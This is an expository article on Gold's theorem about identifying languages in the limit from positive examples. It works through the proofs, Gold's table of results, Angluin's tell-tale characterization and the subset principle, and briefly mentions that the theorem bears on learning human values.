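# Gold's theorem on learning from positive examples, and what it implies for learning human values

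## Gold's model of learning a language from examples

Gold's theorem is a result in the mathematical theory of learning. The American mathematician and computer scientist E. Mark Gold published it in his 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. It concerns a learner that sees only correct examples and has to work out from them exactly which items are correct. Gold proved that no learner can be sure of doing this if the possible sets of correct items include every finite set and at least one infinite set.

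Gold had human language in mind, and linguists, psychologists and philosophers have since argued over what his theorem implies about children. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, found that many of them had misread it. The proof does not use grammar, however, and applies to any set of correct items, including the acts that a moral code permits. A child who watches how decent people behave, or a machine that trains on records of approved conduct, is in something like the position of Gold's learner. How similar their positions are depends on the exact terms of the model.

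Gold first described the model in a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. According to Shafer's 2021 lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit*, which are named after Gold's paper, it was a popular formal account of learning until the 1980s, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed one in which the learner only has to be approximately right, with high probability. Interest has revived with large language models, which also learn to produce grammatical sentences from correct examples. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) traces the revival to a 2024 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan.

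### What Gold wanted to know

In 1967, Gold wanted to define precisely what it means to be able to speak a language, so that he could study in theory how a machine might come to do it (quoted in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, a 2007 survey by Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles of the research that followed). Gold observed that people generally cannot write down the rules of the language they speak, so a machine has to learn the language from less direct information, namely examples. He asked which sets of possible languages a learner could master in this way, and how the answer changes with the kind of examples it gets.

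The way children learn language gave a reason to study learning from correct examples alone. Shafer notes that a child is likely to hear "don't tickle me", but much less likely to hear "don't giggle me" with some sign that it is ungrammatical. Correcting the child's own mistakes might provide this information, but psycholinguists held that children learn grammar without such correction. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) still gives the usual reasons, which are that adults rarely tell children a sentence was wrong and that children do not fully take in the corrections they get. Flammarion and colleagues call the claim that children learn without correction "now-contentious". If it is true, a model that includes marked mistakes gives the learner help that children do not get. Gold did not build the claim into the model, though. The 1967 paper covers learning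 both with and without marked mistakes, so that readers can see how much the mistakes help.

### The parts of the model

An *alphabet* is a finite set of symbols, such as the letters a and b, and a *string* is a finite sequence of those symbols, such as abba. A *language* is any set of strings. The set {ab, ba} is a language, and so is the infinite set of all strings that begin with a. In a model of English, the symbols might be words and the language might be the set of grammatical sentences.

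This notion of language leaves out meaning and use, and Gold called the languages of the model "too simple to do anything with". Johnson thinks Gold conceded too much, because a string can include a description of what a sentence means and of the setting in which somebody might say it, and the theorem still holds. It also holds for strings that describe acts and their circumstances. Shafer introduces the model with sets of whole numbers instead of strings. A teacher who has a set in mind reveals 6, 18 and 60, and the learner guesses the multiples of 6. The teacher then reveals 14, and the learner has to widen its guess to the even numbers.

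A *class* of languages is the set of candidates from which the target comes, for example all languages that have exactly one string. The learner's designer may know the class and build the learner to suit it, but does not know which member is the target. Learnability is a property of the class, not of a single language. Any single language is trivially learnable, since a function that answers "English" whatever its input has, in Gold's sense, learned English. The difficulty arises only when one learner has to be able to learn every language in a class.

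A *learner* is any function that takes the examples seen so far and returns a guess at the target language. For example, a learner could always guess English, or always guess exactly the set of strings it has seen. Each guess is a finite description, because an infinite language can't be written out in full. Gold allowed the description to be either a program that determines whether any given string belongs to the language or a program that prints the language's strings one after another. Gold also required that a computer be able to calculate the learner's guesses. Johnson drops this requirement, which makes a proof of impossibility stronger because it covers more learners. Neither limits the learner's memory or the time it may spend on a guess.

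The examples come in one of two forms. A *text* is an endless sequence that contains every string of the target at least once and no other string. For the language with members ab and ba, one text alternates between them, and another opens with a thousand copies of ab before ba appears. Strings can come in any order and can repeat, as they must when the language is finite. The learner can therefore rely on every example being correct and on every string of the target eventually appearing. Shafer explains the second guarantee as a matter of fairness, since a learner could not find out about a string that the teacher never showed. There is no guarantee about when a given string will appear.

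An *informant* is an infinite sequence that includes every string over the alphabet, each labeled as in the target language or not. For the same two-string language, an informant might begin with a (no), ab (yes), b (no), ba (yes).

A learner *identifies a language in the limit* from text if, on every text for that language, it eventually guesses the language correctly and never changes its guess again. It identifies a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class, and a class is learnable if some learner identifies it. For example, a learner that always guesses "English" identifies the class containing only English, but no larger class.

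### A learning session

Take a class of four languages over the letters a and b, leaving the empty string out of all of them:

- *Equal*: some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in ab and aabb.
- *Both*: one or more a's followed by one or more b's, which adds strings such as aab.
- *Sorted*: a's followed by b's, where either letter may be missing, which adds strings such as bb.
- *All*: every string of a's and b's, which adds strings such as ba.

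Each language on the list contains the one before it. Suppose the learner always guesses the first language on the list that contains every string seen so far, and the target is *Sorted*. A session could go like this.

| Step | Example | Learner's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aabb | *Equal* |
| 2 | ab | *Equal* |
| 3 | aaabbb | *Equal* |
| 4 | aab | *Both* |
| 5 | aabb | *Both* |
| 6 | abbb | *Both* |
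| 7 | bb | *Sorted* |
| 8 | aaaa | *Sorted* |
| 9 | ab | *Sorted* |
| 10 | aabbb | *Sorted* |

The guess changes for the last time at step 7, because every later example comes from *Sorted* and so cannot contradict it. If the text had opened with bb, the learner would have been right from the first step, and if no string like bb or aaaa had appeared until the millionth step, it would have guessed wrong at every step until then. Either outcome counts as success. The same learner also identifies the other three languages. If the target is *Both*, for instance, the text must eventually contain a string with unequal numbers of a's and b's. That string rules out *Equal*, and nothing in the text will rule out *Both*. The class of four languages is therefore learnable.

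The learner does not know at step 7 that its guess is now correct. Its guess had also stayed the same from step 1 to step 3 and from step 4 to step 6, and it was wrong both times. The learner cannot distinguish the run of *Sorted* that begins at step 7 from those earlier runs; only someone who knows the target can tell that this one will last. Shafer compares this with science, where researchers abandon a hypothesis when an observation contradicts it, but no observation proves the hypothesis they are left with. Lange and colleagues note that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether a learner has reached its final guess.

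### Announcing success and meeting a deadline

Gold also defined two standards stricter than identification in the limit. In *finite identification*, the learner must at some point correctly announce that its guess is right. In *fixed-time identification*, it must have the correct answer by a step chosen in advance.

Even the class of four languages fails the test of announcement. Suppose the learner announces *Equal* after seeing aabb, ab and aaabbb. Those three strings could also begin a text for *Both*, and on that text the announcement would be false. More examples from *Equal* would not help, because *Both* contains them all. The learner can safely announce only *All*, and only after a string such as ba has ruled out the other three.

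A deadline is even harder to meet, and Johnson gives a short argument that it rules out nearly every class. Suppose two languages in a class share a string, and the learner must name the right language by step n. A text for either language can begin with n copies of the shared string. After those n examples the learner can have named at most one of the two languages, so it misses the deadline on a text for the other. The argument works for every n, so a later deadline does not help. A class can be learned by a deadline only if no two of its languages share a string, in which case the first example identifies the language.

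A learner can sometimes announce that it has identified the language even when it can't guarantee doing so by a fixed time. Suppose one language consists of ab and aa, and another of ab and bb. The learner can announce which language it is seeing as soon as aa or bb appears. One of them must appear eventually, but the text may repeat ab any number of times first.

Identification in the limit therefore sets no deadline, so a learner that settles at step 7 and one that settles after a trillion steps meet the standard equally well. A class can be learnable in this sense and still take too long to learn in practice. But a class that is not learnable in this sense is not learnable under stricter standards either, such as those that require the learner to announce the right answer or have it by a deadline. A learner that could do either could repeat that answer from then on, and so identify the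 class in the limit.

### Learning every finite language

A learner can succeed even when the class has infinitely many languages rather than four. It can identify the class of all finite languages, which includes languages of every finite size, with the simple rule of always guessing exactly the set of strings seen so far.

If the target is a finite language, each of its strings appears in the text for the first time at some step. Because there are finitely many strings, there is a last such step, N. From step N on, the set of strings seen so far equals the target, because a text contains only strings from the target. The guess is therefore correct at step N and never changes afterward. For example, if the target consists of ab, ba and aab, and the text begins ab, ba, ab, ab, aab, then N is 5.

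This learner can never tell that it has finished. However long it has gone without seeing a new string, the language could still be a larger finite one, and the next example could be a string it hasn't seen. There is also no fixed number of examples after which it is sure to have finished, because the last new string can first appear arbitrarily late in the text.

The rule never goes beyond the evidence. This works for a finite language but fails for an infinite one, because every guess is a finite set and the learner must keep changing it forever as new strings arrive. To identify an infinite language, a learner must settle on its final guess after finitely many examples, so, as Lange and colleagues point out, it must generalise from the strings it has seen to infinitely many that it has not.

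## The theorem and its proof

The rule that identifies every finite language fails once an infinite language is added to the class. A class is *superfinite* if it contains every finite language over some alphabet and at least one infinite language. Gold proved that no superfinite class is identifiable in the limit from text (Theorem I.8 of the 1967 paper), so no other rule would work either.

Adding a single infinite language, such as the language of all strings of a's, to the class of all finite languages makes the class impossible to identify in the limit from positive examples. Adding more languages cannot make it identifiable again, because a learner that identified the larger class would also identify the smaller one.

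Johnson proves, more generally, that any class that contains an ascending chain together with its union is unlearnable from text. An *ascending chain* is an infinite sequence of languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, in which every language after the first has all the strings of the one before it and at least one more. The *union* of the chain, L∞, is the language made up of all the strings in these languages.

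*Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) spells out how Gold's version follows from Johnson's. If we list the strings of an infinite language in a superfinite class, the first string alone forms a finite language, the first two form a larger one, and so on. These languages form an ascending chain whose union is the infinite language. The superfinite class contains both the chain and the infinite language, so it is unlearnable by Johnson's version.

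### Building a text that defeats the learner

The simplest example uses an alphabet with only the letter a. Let Lₙ be the language of all strings of one to n a's, so L₁ is {a} and L₂ is {a, aa}. Their union, L∞, is the language of all nonempty strings of a's. The class consists of L∞ and all the Lₙ.

For any learner, we can imagine an adversary who sees the learner's guess after each example before choosing the next one. The adversary works in stages.

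1. In stage 1, show the string a over and over until the learner guesses L₁.
2. In stage 2, show aa, and then keep alternating between a and aa until the learner guesses L₂.
3. In stage n, show the string of n a's, and then keep cycling through all the strings of Lₙ until the learner guesses Lₙ. Then go on to stage n + 1.

Every string the adversary presented in earlier stages also belongs to Lₙ, so at stage n the examples so far could be the beginning of a text for either Lₙ or L∞.

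Suppose first that every stage ends. For every n, the string of n a's appears at the start of stage n, so the sequence contains every string of a's and nothing else, which makes it a text for L∞. On this text the learner guesses L₁ at the end of stage 1, L₂ at the end of stage 2, and so on. It changes its guess infinitely many times, so it does not identify L∞.

Suppose instead that some stage never ends, say stage 7. The sequence then cycles through the seven strings of L₇ forever, which makes it a text for L₇. The learner never guesses L₇ during this stage, since that guess would have ended it, so the learner does not identify L₇. It may settle on L∞, which is too large, stay with L₆, which is too small, or keep switching among wrong guesses.

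In both cases the learner fails on a text for some language in the class. The argument does not depend on how the learner arrives at its guesses, so no learner can learn the class.

The adversary is only a way of describing the text. A learner is a function, so its guess after any finite sequence of examples is fixed, and the text that defeats it exists even if nobody watches the learner and builds it. Johnson likewise says that "peeking inside" the learner's head is a metaphor in his version of the proof.

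### What the argument needs from the class

The proof does not depend on the languages in this example being finite. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) give a version in which every candidate language is infinite. Their class consists of arithmetic progressions of integers, such as 3, 5, 7 and so on, including progressions that are infinite in both directions. The argument uses only the sets of all integers from −1 upward, all integers from −2 upward, and so on, together with their union, the set of all integers.

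Stage 5, for example, begins with −5 and the lowest positive number that has not yet appeared, then continues upward until the learner guesses "all integers from −5 upward". If the learner never makes that guess, the sequence is a text for exactly that set, and the learner has failed on it. If every stage ends, the sequence is a text for the set of all integers, and the learner has failed on that set too, because each stage ended with a different guess that left out some integers. Each stage has to add a positive number as well as a negative one, because otherwise a learner that guessed quickly could end every stage before any more positive numbers appeared, and the sequence would not be a text for the set of all integers.

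The proof also needs the chain to be endless. Suppose the class consists of only L₁ to L₁₀₀₀ and L∞. A learner can then always guess the smallest language in the class that contains every string so far. If the target is L∞, a string of more than 1,000 a's must eventually appear, and after that only L∞ fits. The adversary's plan fails because there is no stage 1,001. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes, Gold showed that every class with finitely many languages is learnable, which is why the four-language class of *Equal*, *Both*, *Sorted* and *All* caused no difficulty. The union must be in the class too. Without L∞, a learner that guesses the smallest fitting language can identify every language in the endless chain.

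A class can also be unlearnable without containing an ascending chain. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* considers the set of all integers together with every set that lacks exactly one integer. None of the sets with a missing integer lies inside another, so there is no ascending chain. An adversary can list the integers, leaving out 4, say, until the learner guesses "all integers except 4". The adversary then shows 4 and does the same with another integer that has not yet appeared. If the learner always makes the expected guess eventually, every integer appears and the learner never settles on one guess. Containing an ascending chain together with its union is therefore sufficient for unlearnability but not necessary. The computer scientist Dana Angluin found the exact condition in 1980.

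### Three learners that fail

Applying the proof to particular learners makes it easier to trust. The three learners below are all tested on the class containing L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, together with L∞.

The first learner always guesses the smallest language that fits. If the longest string so far has n letters, it guesses Lₙ. This learner identifies every finite language in the class, since a text for Lₙ must eventually contain the string of n a's. But on the text a, aa, aaa, aaaa and so on, it guesses L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ and so on, all of which are wrong. Each of the adversary's stages lasts a single step. The learner also fails on every other text for L∞, because any finite set of strings fits inside some Lₙ, so L∞ is never the smallest language that fits.

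An obvious remedy is for the learner to generalize once it has enough evidence. Johnson quotes the philosopher Fiona Cowie, who suggested that a learner could tentatively adopt a universal rule after seeing some number n of instances of it. For example, the second learner could guess the smallest language that fits until it has seen 100 different strings, and guess L∞ from then on. It would then identify L∞ on every text, as well as L₁ to L₉₉.

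It fails on L₁₀₀. Suppose the text shows the strings of one to 100 a's in order and then repeats the string a forever. At step 100 the learner switches to L∞, and nothing later in the text can correct it, because every string in L₁₀₀ is also in L∞. Against this learner, the adversary's first 99 stages take one step each and stage 100 never ends. With a threshold of a million, the learner would identify L₁₀₀ but fail on the language with exactly a million strings. Every threshold fails in this way, because the class includes a finite language with that many strings.

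The third learner can withdraw a generalization. It guesses L∞ as long as new strings keep arriving. If the last 1,000 examples contain no new strings, it switches to the smallest language that fits, and it returns to L∞ if another new string appears. This is a version of a rule that Johnson mentions, which moves to a smaller language if nothing outside that language turns up for 1,000 examples.

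This learner looks much better than the other two, but it also fails. It identifies every finite language in the class, because once the last new string has appeared, it settles on the right guess after 1,000 more examples. On the text a, aa, aaa and so on, it guesses L∞ from the start and is right. The adversary defeats it by showing a just over a thousand times, then aa just over a thousand times, then aaa, and so on through all the strings of a's. The learner guesses L∞, then L₁, then L∞ again when aa arrives, then L₂, and keeps switching forever, although the target is L∞.

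A learner that waits longer before guessing L₂ still fails. To identify L₂, it must eventually guess L₂ on a text that contains only a and aa, and the adversary can keep presenting those two strings until it does.

### A second proof, by locking sequences

Shafer gives a shorter proof based on an idea from a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum. The first proof follows the learner stage by stage, while this one assumes that the learner succeeds on the infinite language and derives a failure from that.

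A *locking sequence* for a learner and a language L is a finite sequence of strings from L after which the learner guesses L and continues to guess L, whatever further strings from L it receives.

Blum and Blum's lemma states that if a learner identifies L, then L has a locking sequence for that learner. Suppose that L has none. Then whenever the learner guesses L after a finite sequence of strings from L, some continuation with strings from L brings it to a different guess. An adversary can use this to build a text from any list of all the strings in L. It shows the first string on the list and then, if the learner is guessing L, adds a continuation that brings the learner to a different guess. It does the same for each later string on the list. The result contains every string of L and no others, so it is a text for L, and the learner is wrong infinitely often on it. This contradicts the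 assumption that the learner identifies L.

To prove the theorem, suppose a learner identifies every language in a superfinite class, and let L∞ be an infinite language in that class.

1. By the lemma, there is a locking sequence for L∞ and this learner.
2. Let F be the set of strings in that sequence. F is finite, so it belongs to the class.
3. Show the learner the locking sequence, and then repeat its first string forever. This is a text for F, since it contains every string in F and no others.
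4. All of these strings also belong to L∞, so the learner goes on guessing L∞ forever. F is finite and L∞ is not, so the guess is wrong, and the learner does not identify F.

For the learner that generalizes after 100 different strings, the strings of one to 100 a's form a locking sequence for L∞, and F is L₁₀₀, the same language it failed to learn before. The learner that always guesses the smallest fitting language has no locking sequence for L∞, because a longer string always changes its guess. It therefore fails to learn L∞, as the lemma implies.

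With a small change, the proof also covers Johnson's version, in which F need not belong to the class. Suppose the locking sequence is aa, aaaa. The class of strings of a's does not contain {aa, aaaa}, but both strings are in L₄. A text for L₄ can start with aa, aaaa and then repeat a, aa, aaa, aaaa forever, and the learner will keep guessing L∞. Any locking sequence contains finitely many strings, so some language in the chain contains them all. Alves uses this argument for any ascending chain.

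The lemma guarantees that a locking sequence exists, but a learner need not reach one on every text, as *Normal Forms for (Semantically) Witness-Based Learners in Inductive Inference* (2020) makes explicit. For example, a learner could always guess L∞, except that it guesses L₅ for one step the first time the examples depart from the order a, aa, aaa and so on. It identifies L∞, since it makes at most one wrong guess on any text. But it never locks on the text that keeps to the order, because a departure at the next step would still change its guess. The sequence a, a, a does lock it, because the departure has already happened. The proof needs only one locking sequence, and repeating a forever gives a text for L₁ on which this learner settles on L∞, so it fails on L₁.

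The second proof also shows that learning fails because the finite sample after which a learner generalizes for good could be the entire target. Shafer calls the resulting error over-generalization, in which the learner has settled on a language that is too large and every later example fits it.

### Which learners the theorem covers

The theorem is that for every learner, there is a language in the class and a text for that language on which the learner fails, where the language and text depend on the learner. The learner that guesses the smallest fitting language fails only on L∞. The learner that generalizes after 100 different strings succeeds on L∞ but fails on L₁₀₀ and every language above it in the chain. The learner that can withdraw its generalization fails on some texts for L∞ and succeeds on others.

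The language on which a learner fails depends on the learner. There is no language on which every learner fails, because a learner that always guesses that language identifies it on every text. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of success on every target in the class and every text for it, but it does not imply that a particular learner will fail on the target it actually faces. Clark (2002), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, stresses how demanding this guarantee is, since the learner has to succeed on every text "no matter how bizarre or misleading".

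By contrast, the theorem covers every possible learner. The psychologists Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff played it down in 1996 because "Gold's learner was an unbiased learner", and Cowie objected that children have limited memory and do not test every possible grammar. Johnson replies that the proof also applies to learners with biases, strategies and poor memories. Neither forgetting some of the examples nor remembering them all helps a learner. Computing power does not help either, since Johnson's version applies even to functions that no computer could calculate.

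Johnson suspects that the critics confused the theorem with Gold's positive results. To prove that some classes are learnable, Gold used a learner that goes through a list of the candidates and guesses the first one that fits the examples. One successful learner is enough for such a proof, whether or not it resembles a child. Proving that a class is unlearnable requires showing that every learner fails, so the result cannot depend on the peculiarities of any one learner.

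The theorem therefore still applies to a learner with a built-in preference among the candidates. Cowie also proposed that the learner might prefer more general hypotheses. In the class of strings of a's, such a learner would guess L∞ at the first example and never have a reason to change its guess, so it would fail on every finite language in the class. A learner that preferred smaller languages would instead fail on L∞.

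Built-in knowledge can help if it removes candidates from the class. Suppose the target is known to have either fewer than 100 strings or infinitely many. The class then shrinks to L₁ to L₉₉ and L∞, and the learner that generalizes after 100 different strings identifies every language in it. The same learner now succeeds because its built-in assumption is true of every remaining candidate, and it would fail again if the target could be L₁₀₀.

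Gold's Theorem I.8 holds even if the learner only has to succeed on texts that a computer program can generate, so the texts that defeat it need not be too strange for a real process to produce. In the example with strings of a's, suppose the learner is a program that names its guesses as L₁, L₂ and so on, or L∞. The adversary can then be a program too, which runs the learner and picks the next string according to the learner's guess.

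### Gold's table of results

Gold tested the model on a series of classes that linguists and logicians already used, each containing the one before it. Johnson summarizes the results as follows.

| Class of languages | Learnable from text? | Learnable from an informant? |
|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | Yes | Yes |
| All finite languages and one infinite language | No | Yes |
| Regular languages | No | Yes |
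| Context-free languages | No | Yes |
| Context-sensitive languages | No | Yes |
| Primitive recursive languages | No | Yes |
| Recursive languages | No | No |
| Recursively enumerable languages | No | No |

The regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages differ in the grammar rules they need. A *regular* grammar builds each string one symbol at a time, from left to right. A *context-free* grammar can replace a placeholder, such as "noun phrase", with any sequence of symbols and placeholders. In a *context-sensitive* grammar, the replacement can also depend on what is next to the placeholder.

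The classes in the last three rows are defined by what computer programs can do. A language is *recursive* if some program can correctly tell, for every string, whether it belongs to the language. It is *primitive recursive* if a program can do this using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. It is *recursively enumerable* if some program lists all its strings, though there may be no program that can always tell when a string is missing from the list.

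The text column follows from the theorem. The second row is the smallest kind of superfinite class, and every class below it contains such a class, so the answer is "no" from the second row down. The one exception is for texts that follow a primitive recursive rule. With an informant, the answer in the second row is "yes", because a string marked as outside the target can refute a guess that is too large.

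The two "no" entries for informants depend on Gold's requirement that a computer be able to calculate the learner's guesses. Without it, a learner could use a list of all recursively enumerable languages, which exists because all programs can be listed, and always guess the first language that agrees with every labeled string so far. Every language ahead of the target on the list would eventually conflict with some label, so the learner would settle on the target. Dropping the requirement would not change any "no" in the text column to a "yes".

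The entries for regular and context-free languages attracted the most attention, since these are standard models of grammar. Any finite language has a regular grammar that spells out each string separately. For the language {ab, ba}, one pair of rules produces ab by writing a and a placeholder X, then replacing X with b. Another pair produces ba in the same way, with its own placeholder. The infinite language of all strings of a's is also regular, since two rules produce it: write a and stop, or write a and continue. The regular languages therefore include every finite language and at least one infinite language, which makes them a superfinite class, so Gold's theorem applies.

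The context-free languages include all the regular ones, so they are unlearnable as well. They also include languages that no regular grammar can produce, such as *Equal*, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, but the proof does not use these. It needs only languages as simple as L₁, L₂, L₃ and L∞. Restricting a class to simpler grammars is therefore not enough to make it learnable from text. A learnable class that contains an infinite language must also leave out some of the finite ones.

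## Which classes can be learned from positive examples alone

Gold's theorem rules out many classes but does not determine which of the others are learnable. Dana Angluin's 1980 theorem does, by giving a condition that a class meets exactly when some learner can identify it from text.

### The tell-tale theorem

A *tell-tale set* for a language L is a finite subset of L that is not contained in any language in the class that is a proper subset of L. Once every string in the set has appeared in a text, the target cannot be one of those smaller languages.

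In the class of *Equal*, *Both*, *Sorted* and *All*, the string bb alone is a tell-tale set for *Sorted*, because neither *Equal* nor *Both* contains it. Similarly, aab works for *Both* and ba for *All*. Any string in *Equal* works for *Equal*, because the class has no smaller language inside it. The strings in a tell-tale set may also belong to a larger language, as bb does to *All*. If the learner guesses *Sorted* when the target is *All*, a string such as ba will eventually appear and rule out *Sorted*. A tell-tale set only has to prevent guesses that are too large, because further examples can correct a guess that is too small.

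Whether a set is a tell-tale depends on the rest of the class. If we add the language of all strings of b's, which lies inside *Sorted* and contains bb, the set {bb} is no longer a tell-tale for *Sorted*, but {aab, bb} still is.

Angluin's theorem is that a class is learnable from text if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale set. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state it this way in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* for *countable* classes, those whose languages we can list, even if the list never ends.

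One half of the proof uses the locking sequences of Blum and Blum. Suppose a learner identifies the class, and let L be any language in it. By their lemma, L has a locking sequence, after which the learner keeps guessing L as long as it sees only strings from L. The strings in that sequence form a tell-tale set. If a proper subset of L were also in the class and contained all of these strings, the learner would fail on that subset, as in the second proof of Gold's theorem, because it would keep guessing L after the locking sequence.

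The same lemma shows why the theorem only needs to cover countable classes. After a locking sequence for L, the learner's guess is L, so two different languages cannot share a locking sequence. There are only countably many finite sequences of strings, so no learner can identify an uncountable class. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) accordingly makes countability an explicit part of the condition.

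For the other half, suppose every language has a tell-tale set, and list the class as K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on. The learner guesses the first language on the list that contains every string seen so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. If no language meets both conditions, it guesses K₁.

Suppose the target is K₅ and does not occur earlier on the list. Its tell-tale set is finite, so at some step all of its strings have appeared, and K₅ qualifies from then on. After that, the learner can be wrong only while one of K₁ to K₄ also qualifies. If K₂, for example, lacks some string of the target, that string will eventually appear and rule K₂ out permanently. If K₂ instead contains the whole target and more, the target is a smaller language inside K₂, so it cannot contain all of K₂'s tell-tale set. Some string in that set therefore never appears, and K₂ never qualifies. After finitely many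 steps, K₅ is the first language on the list that qualifies, and it remains so.

### What a program needs

This proof assumes an ideal learner, a function with the right tell-tale sets built in. A program needs a way to find them. Lange and colleagues survey the case in which a program can decide, for any number i and any string, whether the string belongs to the i-th language of the class. Angluin proved that a computable learner then exists exactly when some procedure lists a tell-tale set for each language.

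The procedure does not have to signal when a list is complete. The learner uses the part of each tell-tale set listed so far. For a while it may guess a language that is too large, because the procedure has not yet listed the string that would have prevented the guess. But only finitely many languages come before the target, and the procedure finishes listing each of their tell-tale sets after a finite time.

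*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses that the existence of tell-tale sets isn't enough. Some classes have one for every language, yet no program can identify them. Lange and colleagues report that a program can still achieve a slightly weaker form of learning for these classes, called *behaviorally correct* learning. From some point on, every guess correctly describes the target, but the learner may keep switching forever between different descriptions, as if it kept replacing one grammar of English with another that produces the same sentences.

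### Gold's chain fails the test

In Gold's example, Lₙ contains the strings of one to n a's, and L∞ contains all strings of a's. The string of n a's is by itself a tell-tale set for Lₙ. L∞ has no tell-tale set, because if the longest string in a finite set of strings of a's has length m, then Lₘ contains the whole set and is a proper subset of L∞. The class is therefore unlearnable, since every language in a learnable class must have a tell-tale set.

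The same argument applies to any infinite ascending chain together with its union. Each string in the union belongs to some language in the chain, so for any finite set of these strings, the largest of those languages contains the whole set. This remains true if some languages are removed and only L₁₀, L₁₀₀, L₁₀₀₀ and so on remain, because each finite set still fits inside one of them. If the chain instead ends at L₁₀₀₀, the set containing just the string of 1,001 a's is a tell-tale set for L∞.

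The test also covers the unlearnable class that has no ascending chain, which consists of the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. Any finite set of integers leaves out some integer k, so it fits inside the set that lacks only k. The set of all integers therefore has no tell-tale set. If we remove the set of all integers from the class, no remaining member lies inside another, so any single integer is a tell-tale for every set that contains it, and the class becomes learnable. The learner can guess that the missing integer is the one nearest to zero that has not appeared, choosing the positive one in a tie.

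That success depends on every example being correct. Tell-tale sets protect a learner from a misleading order of examples, but not from false ones. Li and colleagues point out that if a text may contain one false example, a list of all the integers could be a text for any set in the class, with the integer missing from that set as the false example. No learner can then tell the sets apart.

### Classes that pass

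The easiest case is a class in which no two languages share a string. No language lies inside another, so any single string forms a tell-tale set for the language that contains it.

The classes of *finite thickness*, in which each string belongs to only finitely many of the languages, form a much wider group. Angluin proved that every such class is learnable, and for an ideal learner this follows quickly from her theorem. Let w be a string in a language L. Only finitely many languages in the class contain w, and for each of these that is a proper subset of L, we can choose a string of L that it lacks. These strings together with w form a tell-tale set for L.

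Angluin's own example was the *pattern languages*. A pattern is a sequence of letters and variables, such as xax, and its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with one or more letters, using the same replacement wherever the variable recurs. Replacing x with b in xax gives bab, and replacing it with ab gives abaab. Because a variable stands for at least one letter, a pattern is never longer than the strings it produces. Over the letters a and b, the string ab can come only from the patterns ab, ax, xb, xy and x, so it belongs to exactly five pattern languages. Every other string also belongs to finitely many, so the class has finite thickness.

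Pattern languages can form an infinite descending chain. The language of x contains that of ax, which contains that of aax, and so on. Such a chain does not by itself prevent learning from positive examples. An infinite ascending chain is impossible, because every language in it would contain the strings of the first, and each string belongs to only finitely many pattern languages.

The class of pattern languages loses finite thickness if a variable may also stand for the empty string, because the string a then belongs to the languages of axx, axxx, axxxx and so on. A class without finite thickness can still be learnable, as the class of all finite languages is. Whether these pattern languages are learnable remained an open question for many years until, as Lange and colleagues recount, Daniel Reidenbach proved that they are not for several alphabet sizes.

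Another of Angluin's examples makes the reason easier to see. It uses expressions made of letters joined together, with a mark on any part that may repeat. One such expression is repeated b's followed by j copies of "repeated a's, then repeated b's". If "repeated" means one or more times, the expression produces the strings that begin and end with b and have exactly j blocks of a's, so different values of j give languages with no string in common. If "repeated" means zero or more times, the expression produces all strings of a's and b's with at most j blocks of a's. These languages form an ascending chain whose union is the set of all strings of a's and b's, and that set also has an expression. The same expressions define a learnable class under the first reading and an unlearnable one under the second.

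Combining languages can have a similar effect. Take the class containing the language of all strings and every language that has just one string. Each string belongs to exactly two languages, so the class has finite thickness. If we add all unions of up to three of these languages, the class is still learnable, and any four strings are a tell-tale set for the language of all strings. The class also stays learnable if we replace three with any other fixed limit, or start from any other class of finite thickness. But if we allow unions of any finite number of languages, our example class contains every nonempty finite language and an infinite one, so by Gold's proof it can't be learned.

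### Guessing the smallest language that fits

Positive examples never refute a guess that is too large, which is called the *subset problem*. The usual remedy is the *subset principle*, which is to always guess the smallest language that fits the examples. Lange and colleagues trace it to Robert Berwick and Kenneth Wexler, among others. There may be several such languages, none inside another, so a precise version needs a tie-break. The learner can go through a list of the languages in the class and guess the first one that fits the examples and contains no smaller language that also fits.

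An ideal learner using this rule can identify every class that is learnable at all, without knowing the tell-tale sets. Once the target's tell-tale set has appeared, no smaller language fits the examples, so the target qualifies. A language earlier on the list that lacks some string of the target is ruled out when that string appears, and one that contains the whole target and more does not qualify, because the target is a smaller language that fits. The rule fails on L∞ in Gold's chain, but no other rule could identify every language in that chain either.

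A program cannot always follow the rule of guessing a language only when no smaller one fits the examples, because checking this may require searching through infinitely many candidates. Lange and Zeugmann constructed a class that a program can identify only by sometimes guessing a language that is too large. Their construction uses the fact that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

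One learnable class is built from a numbered list of all programs. For each k, it contains the language Aₖ, which is every string of k a's followed by any number of b's. If the k-th program, run on its own number, stops after t steps, the class also contains the finite languages of k a's followed by at most one b, at most two b's, and so on up to t. A learner can find k by counting the a's in any example, then run the k-th program as it reads more examples. It guesses Aₖ while the program is running. If the program stops after t steps, the learner switches to the smallest finite language that fits the examples, or stays with Aₖ if some string has more than t b's. It succeeds, but it may hold a guess that is too large for a long time and then drop it even though no example has contradicted it.

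Suppose a learner could identify the class without ever guessing too large a language. We could then find out whether the k-th program stops by showing the learner k a's with no b, then with one b, then with two, and so on until it guessed Aₖ. It would eventually do so, because these strings form a text for Aₖ. Let m be the largest number of b's shown by then. If the k-th program stopped only after more than m steps, the class would contain a finite language that fitted the examples, and Aₖ would be too large a guess for that language. So the k-th program stops within m steps or never, and we could tell which by running it for m steps. That would solve the halting problem, so no such learner exists.

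### Complexity inside a language and nesting between languages

Angluin's condition concerns only which languages contain which finite sets. It does not depend on grammar rules, or on how hard it is to describe a language or recognize its strings, although several well-known accounts of Gold's theorem attribute the difficulty of learning to these factors.

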